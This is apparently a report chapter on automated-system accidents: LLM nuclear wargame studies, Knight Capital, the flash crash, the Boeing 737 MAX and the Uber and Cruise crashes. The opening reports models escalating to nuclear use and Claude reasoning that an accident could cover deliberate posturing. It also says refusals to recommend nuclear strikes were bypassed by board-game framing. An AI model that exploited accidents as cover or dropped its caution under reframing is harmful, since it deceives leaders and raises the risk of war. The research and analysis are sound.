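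The games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action had been changed was told that the change was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way. In one, it had chosen strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into a full nuclear exchange. Models sometimes tried to take advantage of their accidents. Claude reasoned that one of its own "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". An AI adviser that reasoned this way in a real crisis could discourage leaders from promptly explaining an accident, even though the explanation might prevent a war.

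### How much the simulations prove

The accident rule is also a weakness of the study. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that they could only escalate the conflict. Of the three all-out wars, only Gemini's was deliberate. Payne reports this, but his totals include the accidental wars, so the table makes GPT-5.2 look more willing to start an all-out war than it was.

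The critique's other, more serious complaint is that the rules gave a player that wanted to win good reason to escalate. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting had primed the models, by pointing out that they behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would escalate if the rules rewarded compromise. In a later simulation described by War on the Rocks, players set their own goals and avoided war in both of the first two runs. However, one run included nuclear demonstrations, and two runs are too few to settle the matter.

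Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models reveal little about how people would behave in a crisis. They also expect models to favour escalation because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. They are probably right on both points, but someone deciding whether to use a model as an adviser needs to know how the model behaves, and a bias learned from that writing can still affect its advice.

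The models may have behaved as they did because nothing real was at stake in these games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The refusals suggest that a model could be more cautious in a real crisis. But a change of framing easily removed that caution, and the exercises that military staffs regularly run could have the same effect.

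Touchent tested nine models on whether to launch a nuclear attack. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of the English runs but in none of the Japanese runs. In a separate test with an English prompt, an instruction to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93 to 37 per cent. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

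The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 situations, half of them crises that could escalate, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model chose using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose nuclear threats 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

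All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, and chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. No single figure can therefore describe how aggressive a model is. Developers have since released newer models, which would need their own tests.

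The instability may be a bigger problem for an adviser than the average level of aggression. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. In the crises, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked once would see a confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might reverse it. Asking each question many times and showing the spread of answers would reveal the disagreement, but consistent answers can also be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

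AI advice could also be useful if its role were limited. The LessWrong critique suggests systems that could advise against an escalation but never start or recommend one. Mistaken advice against escalating would delay a response, but a country whose submarines would survive an attack can usually wait. Nobody has tested whether leaders would listen to such advice.

### Promises to keep people in control

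On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some form of this commitment by August 2026: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea had not.

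The Lima statement is a political promise with no inspections to enforce it, and compliance would be difficult to check anyway. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could use neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. The wider system of nuclear agreements has also weakened, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

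The promise also covers only the final decision. The United States plans a network that would use AI to analyse battlefield data and would connect with nuclear command and communications. A president could keep full control of the launch order and still rely on a threat assessment produced by software. People were also in control during the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and they needed some way to doubt what their screens showed. A commitment to keep satellite and radar warnings separate, and to show officers the original readings beside any AI assessment, would protect that ability more directly.

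## Trading programs that failed within minutes

During the nuclear false alarms, officers had at least a few minutes to compare displays. Automated trading leaves much less time, because a program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a fault. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about twenty minutes. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Official accounts trace both events to conventional software that followed written rules.

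### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received "parent" orders and sent each one to the exchanges as one or more smaller "child" orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, traces the failure back nine years.

In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If someone had switched Power Peg on after that, it would have kept sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

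In July 2012, Knight was preparing SMARS for the New York Stock Exchange's new scheme for small investors. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

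Starting at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously.

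Knight's technicians searched for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a software failure, but here it activated Power Peg on those servers too, because the new orders carried a flag that triggered it in the old code.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The malfunction cost Knight about $10 million a minute and nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

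Scharre defines the damage potential of an automated system as the harm it could do before a person can correct it. Knight's unwanted shares were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped SMARS almost at once. A cap on the size of single orders would not have stopped it, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares each. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limit, gave no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

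Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders. An American rule already required brokers to have automatic limits, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The $12 million penalty was the first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

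### The flash crash, 2010

No single faulty software release explains the flash crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, wrote the official account. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records its publication in September 2010, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

Prices were already swinging widely that afternoon and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The seller's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

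Such a rule works if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, bought some of the contracts at first, then began trading them back and forth among themselves. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their holdings by only about 200. This raised the volume without adding buyers who would keep the contracts. For example, if volume rose from 10,000 contracts in one minute to 30,000 in the next, the program's target would rise from 900 to 2,700, even if all the extra trades were between the same few firms.

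Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders they classed as intermediaries, who buy from sellers and soon resell, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Judging by how their holdings changed with prices, high-frequency traders did not behave differently from the previous three days, but slower market makers did. The fast programs therefore seem to have followed their usual strategies, which did not produce enough buying in these conditions.

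The fall spread to shares because some traders bought the cheap futures while selling the corresponding shares or funds. By 2:45:28, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

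The pause did not protect individual shares. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. At one point, Apple traded for almost $100,000 a share. These prices were possible because some firms kept "stub quotes" in the market, offers so far from the real price that nobody expected a trade. When the ordinary buyers left, only stub quotes remained to fill automatic sell orders. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

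### The dispute over what caused it

In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing". A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel, to make others believe supply or demand is greater than it is. Sarao's program kept large sell orders just far enough from the current price that they would rarely be carried out. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up between 20 and 29 per cent of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market on the day of the crash. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers, and pleaded guilty to spoofing in a related criminal case.

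Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubted that Sarao's spoofing could have caused the collapse. They examined every E-mini order down to the millisecond, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked only at completed trades. They found that order imbalances as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices, and that the large sale, in a market already short of buyers, was enough to explain the crash. The timing also makes Sarao a less likely cause, because his program's orders were gone by 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest fall began. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out the possibility that those orders drove some buyers away earlier. Sarao's admission is good evidence that he spoofed, but he was in no better position than the researchers to know what caused the crash.

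The large sale may not be the whole explanation either. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that the trading that normally keeps linked markets' prices in line broke down, so the seller could reach only the buyers in the futures market. This is compatible with the official account, and it helps explain why a sale that was small compared with the whole American stock market did so much damage.

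The two accidents therefore need different remedies. A second technician or an enforced limit could have saved Knight, because SMARS was doing something nobody at the firm wanted. In the flash crash, the selling program sold as instructed and the fast traders kept their holdings small, as they usually did. Each firm could have tested its own program thoroughly and found nothing wrong. The flash crash is much closer to Perrow's idea of an accident that arises from the interaction of working parts.

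### Pauses and order limits

The 2010 pause was meant to interrupt a chain of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the exchange's computer found that these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, it stopped all trades for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during that time. An auction then set a new starting price.

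CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause led to the recovery by letting buyers return. Aldrich and colleagues were less sure. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began labelling these trades as late. Aldrich and colleagues suggested that the recovery may have started because traders could again tell which prices were current. They called this idea preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary too.

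In June 2010, the SEC approved a "circuit breaker" for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains. This would very probably have stopped Accenture's fall long before the price reached one cent. Regulators later replaced the rule with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. Trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of its band.

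Halts are less useful when buyers have a lasting reason to stay away. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, exchanges halted futures trading almost every day. Bloomberg's *Near-Zero Liquidity in S&P Futures Means ‘Slippage’ Risk Is High* (2020) reported that traders were offering to buy or sell only a few E-mini contracts at a time, when a month earlier they had offered more than 1,000. The halts may still have prevented something worse, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Halts also require someone with authority over the market. When the British pound had a flash crash in October 2016, no single exchange could stop all currency trading.

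Limits on orders act before the price has moved. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulated a distressed seller whose orders could not exceed a set share of the last minute's trading volume. Flash crashes almost never happened when that share was below a critical level, and waiting longer between orders also made them rarer. The result supports order limits, but the critical level in a real market would depend on how many buyers there were.

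Trading volume is still a poor guide to how easily a market can absorb sales. On 7 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, E-mini trading volume was 99 per cent above its first-quarter average, while the number of orders waiting in the market had fallen by 68 per cent from the previous week. CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth* warns that waiting orders alone can also mislead, and recommends measuring how far trades move the price. In 2010, a selling program that slowed down when its own sales moved the price would have been safer than one that responded only to volume.

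### AI models that trade alike

The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, has repeatedly warned that AI could make such episodes worse. In April 2025, its *Financial Stability in Focus* described how firms using more advanced AI could come to hold similar investments and react the same way under stress. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that trading agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all responded identically to the same signal, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined how agents at different firms react to similar information or to one another, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

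These are assessments of what could happen. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank is using simulations to test for "herding", in which traders all sell together. The concern is plausible because many firms could build their agents on the same few models. In 2010, buyers with different strategies eventually returned. If most buyers used the same model as the sellers, fewer would have a reason to return.

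The Bank has also explored "kill switches" for trading, according to the title of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A switch that cut off SMARS would have been ideal for Knight. A kill switch would be harder to use against a hundred agents that were each selling moderately and within their limits, because none of them would be malfunctioning. Switching them all off would also remove any that would still buy.

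### From a flash crash to a "flash war"

Scharre has compared the flash crash with a possible "flash war", in which opposing automated weapons react to one another faster than commanders can intervene. The two are similar, but exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades afterwards. They cancelled nearly 21,000 trades after the flash crash, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Opposing militaries have no shared authority that can halt both sides at once, and a missile strike that has killed people can't be reversed.

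A pause would also be less useful in a war than in a market. When shares become far too cheap, someone can profit by buying them, so a few seconds without trading may be enough for the price to recover. After an exchange of fire, neither side has a similar incentive to hold back, and each may use a pause to prepare its next attack. Enemies would probably also find it harder to agree on what had happened, because they would have no shared record, and researchers with a record of every E-mini order were still arguing about the flash crash years later.

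The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because Knight could have limited its own program without a referee. A military can likewise set a maximum number of shots that an automated weapon may fire before a person has to approve more. This would contain one side's malfunction and slow an exchange of fire between two sides, even if the enemy adopted no such limit. The number is hard to choose, because if it is too low, an enemy could use up the allowance with cheap decoys and then send the real attack.

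## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Knight Capital's faulty program kept sending orders because nothing limited how many it could send. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, had a similar weakness. It limited the size of each command to push the nose down but not the number of commands. MCAS was conventional software that followed written rules. A faulty sensor triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

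### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011, Boeing's rival Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737, a 1967 design that sits close to the ground. The existing engines hung only 17 inches above the runway, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains.

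The new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, or loses lift. On the MAX, adding thrust at a steep angle raised the nose further. In one high-speed test turn, pilots also felt the control column's resistance decrease, although the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires it to change smoothly. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not work well enough, so it used software, MCAS. When a sensor indicated a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

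Every MAX had two angle sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

### The two accidents

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told them to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had fixed the problem.

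The following morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with the same faulty sensor. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts indicated that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had not told the pilots that MCAS existed. Each time they raised the nose, MCAS could lower it again, because the sensor still reported a steep angle. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people.

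Indonesia's investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). Their final report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

On 10 March 2019, the left angle sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings after a normal take-off from Addis Ababa. The airline knew of no earlier technical problems with the aircraft. MCAS activated four times. The crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser manually. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

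Some commentators blamed the pilots. The crew on the safe flight to Jakarta did recover, but they had a third pilot to diagnose the problem. Both pilots on Lion Air flight 610 were experienced, with more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on 737s, but airlines routinely fly with junior first officers, so a safe design has to allow for them.

### How the hazard passed review

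Under the FAA's general guidance, the failure of a single component should not be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, but classified this as less than catastrophic because they expected pilots to treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar emergency, and respond within about four seconds. That classification allowed Boeing to use one sensor and rely on pilots' quick reactions instead of adding a second.

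Boeing had evidence as early as 2012 that pilots might react more slowly than it assumed. In a simulator test that year, one of its test pilots reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Two pilots are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but when one of two professionals fails, engineers should test more people or change the design. Boeing mentioned the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

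A panel of international regulators looked for studies behind the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times and found none. American accident investigators reported that Boeing had not tested an MCAS failure together with all the alarms that a faulty angle sensor would trigger. The test pilots had to deal with a moving stabiliser, while the Lion Air crew also had to work out which of several alarms mattered.

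MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it could activate only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load from a sharp manoeuvre) were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. A low-speed stall involves no unusual G-force, so MCAS could no longer require high G-force to activate. Boeing did not repeat its assessment of single and multiple failures after the change, and some certification documents still described the weaker version.

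In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The following June, a colleague answered a similar question by wrongly saying that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty. Another engineer foresaw that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not consider this a safety issue. A meeting that month concluded that no redesign was necessary. The chief project engineer had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly.

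Boeing had a commercial reason to draw little attention to MCAS. It had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change, and investigators could not establish whether the pilot did.

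### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA allows selected employees of a manufacturer to check designs on its behalf. The FAA has too few specialists to examine everything, and these employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer still pays them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had initially kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it handed both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

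In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure". At least four employees in this role had seen or worked on documents about the slow reaction in the simulator, and no rule required them to report it.

Boeing says that it told the FAA about MCAS many times, including its extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff observed the new version during test flights. The international panel agreed that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but found that separate groups had each received only fragments of the information. The panel thought that the FAA would probably have demanded a special review if it had been fully informed. The House committee's report, which Democratic staff wrote, judged both Boeing and the FAA harshly, but the regulators' own panel supports it on this point.

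Delegation removed a chance for someone outside Boeing to ask why MCAS ignored the second sensor. It did not create the fault, though, and an FAA engineer might also have accepted the four-second assumption, since it came from FAA guidance. In later reviews, Boeing and the FAA acknowledged gaps in the analysis and paperwork, but both concluded that nobody had broken the certification rules.

### Why the MAX kept flying

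After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency still let airlines fly the MAX, relying on pilots to manage the risk until Boeing changed the software. On 7 November 2018, it ordered airlines to give crews instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. The order did not mention MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines three days later.

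Fifteen crashes over several decades can make the risk during a short wait seem small. If they were spread evenly over 40 years, for example, the chance of at least one in any five months would be about 14 per cent, and lower while the fleet was still small. But the MAX had its first fatal crash after only 17 months of passenger service, and at that rate the chance of another within five months was about 25 per cent. A single crash is a weak basis for a forecast, but it was a good reason to doubt the lower estimate.

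The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, later told the committee's staff that the reliance on one sensor had not seriously concerned him, because the design depended on pilots intervening. The FAA was therefore managing the risk by assuming that pilots would intervene, the same assumption that had helped to create it. At a meeting in late November, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the new software might be ready in about six weeks. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed 15 weeks later. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019.

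### The redesign

Boeing announced the main changes in 2019. Each removed a specific fault:

| Change | Fault it removed |
|---|---|
| MCAS activates only if both angle sensors agree | One faulty sensor could set it off |
| It activates only once in response to a false reading | Repeated commands could add up until the pilots lost control |
| Pilots can always overcome it by pulling the control column | The stabiliser could overpower the column |
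| Manuals and training cover MCAS | Pilots did not know what was moving the stabiliser |

The first change alone would probably have prevented both accidents, because only one sensor was wrong each time. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is faulty, but MCAS can stay off whenever they disagree, because airliners rarely fly at angles steep enough to need it.

The other changes would still help if both sensors failed in the same way, for instance because ice had jammed them. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two MCAS activations that the pilot did not counter. Limiting MCAS to one activation keeps the aircraft controllable even when the sensor reading is false.

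Boeing had already built these safeguards into a version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. That version compared two sensors, activated only once, had less power, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The MAX version lacked these safeguards, but Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing cited the tanker's good record to regulators as evidence that MCAS was safe.

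The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. The repair took so long partly because reviewers found more safety problems when they examined the aircraft more closely.

### Do AI companies face the same danger?

Barkett and colleagues use the MAX, together with *Challenger* and Three Mile Island, to argue that AI companies are prone to normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs. They identify four mechanisms. Competition makes caution look like an obstacle. Past success makes the next step seem safe. The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Finally, outside oversight loses its independence.

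Boeing's race with Airbus and the chief engineer's ignorance of the test results fit this account well. The argument about oversight is also convincing. AI companies write their own safety policies, run many of the tests and decide whether the results permit a release, and much of the expertise needed to check them exists only inside the companies. The Boeing employees who did work delegated by the regulator at least had a formal duty to represent it.

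Normalisation of deviance fits the MAX less well than *Challenger*, because Boeing's engineers had no long series of harmless MCAS failures to get used to. They made a mistaken assumption early and dismissed the questions about it. Long experience with older 737s may have made everyone too confident, but that is a different process. An AI company would need a different remedy for it, because watching for a gradual decline in standards would not catch an assumption that was wrong from the start.

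Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no proof that AI companies are normalising deviance. When a company revises its safety policy, it may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. To tell the difference, they suggest checking whether its revisions follow new safety findings, which would indicate learning, or follow competitors' moves and become more permissive, which would indicate normalised deviance. Nobody has done this yet, so their warning is plausible but untested.

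One objection to the comparison is that aviation had detailed standards and an experienced regulator, while AI has few settled standards and much newer oversight. Without an agreed norm, it is hard to say what counts as deviance. Barkett and colleagues reply that the industry's current practice then becomes the norm, whatever its quality. The objection therefore weakens the comparison but doesn't make AI look safer. It also makes their remedy harder to apply, because independent inspectors need standards to check against. Standards alone are not enough either, since the MAX complied with the rules.

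MCAS also differed from a learned model in having simple rules that an engineer could read. An engineer could see that it used one sensor and predict what a false reading would do, as some at Boeing partly did. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this difference and think it makes learned models more dangerous, because people cannot correct what they cannot see. A learned model would also be harder to repair. Boeing could add a rule that MCAS must activate only once, whereas retraining a model to remove one fault may change its behaviour in other situations.

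But the MAX's most important faults were outside the calculation itself, in which sensors supplied its data, how far and how often the software could move the stabiliser, and whether pilots knew about it. Engineers can examine and limit these things even when the controller is a learned model. A program outside the model can compare two sensors, count the commands and block any beyond the limit. If the design depends on a person to step in, its developers can test whether ordinary users do so in time, without advance warning and with other alarms sounding.

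## Driverless cars: the Uber and Cruise accidents

A driverless car uses learned models to recognise what its sensors detect, and its engineers write rules for how it should respond. In two well-documented accidents, those rules made a recognition error much more harmful. In March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Investigators found no broken sensor or computer in either car.

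### Tempe, 2018

At about ten at night on 18 March, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's modified Volvo was approaching at 44 mph under computer control, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected the woman from about 350 feet away:

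| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (standing still) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
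| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

To predict an object's path, the software combined its earlier positions with a goal that depended on its label. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It then treated the object as stationary, because a single position gives no direction of travel. When a label lasted long enough for the software to collect several positions, it used the goal for that label and predicted, also wrongly, that the woman was moving along the next lane.

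The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them. Engineers should expect a learned classifier to make mistakes like these. If the software had kept her earlier positions regardless of the label, they would have shown that something was moving steadily across the road.

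The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision, but it was programmed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but no alarm warned the driver until the second was over.

Another rule then prevented hard braking. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and the software braked that hard only if it would avoid a collision altogether. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph. Each full second of braking at the limit takes about 16 mph off a car's speed, which can make a collision much less severe even if braking can't prevent it.

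The Volvo had its own emergency brake, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the computer was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its standard system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the standard car avoided the collision or slowed a lot.

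The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and her last long glance down began six seconds before impact and ended one second before. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, because an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash and rarely checked the recordings from the camera that faced the driver.

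The driver was to blame for watching television, but Uber should have expected some of its drivers to stop paying attention. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and, as Hawley had found with Patriot crews, people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

Uber's later changes suggest that it could have avoided most of these weaknesses. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, put a second crew member back in the car, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking system could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in needless hard braking. In a simulation of the accident, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the time of the actual impact.

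### San Francisco, 2023

Just before 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a woman crossing a street against the signal stopped in a traffic lane because oncoming cars blocked her way. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi travelling at about 18 mph. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

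Cruise (2024) published two inquiries it had commissioned, one by the engineering firm Exponent into the technical causes and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into its dealings with regulators. Exponent found that the car's response depended on the software's estimate of where the impact had occurred. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person. After a side impact, which the software classified as less severe, it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane, away from traffic.

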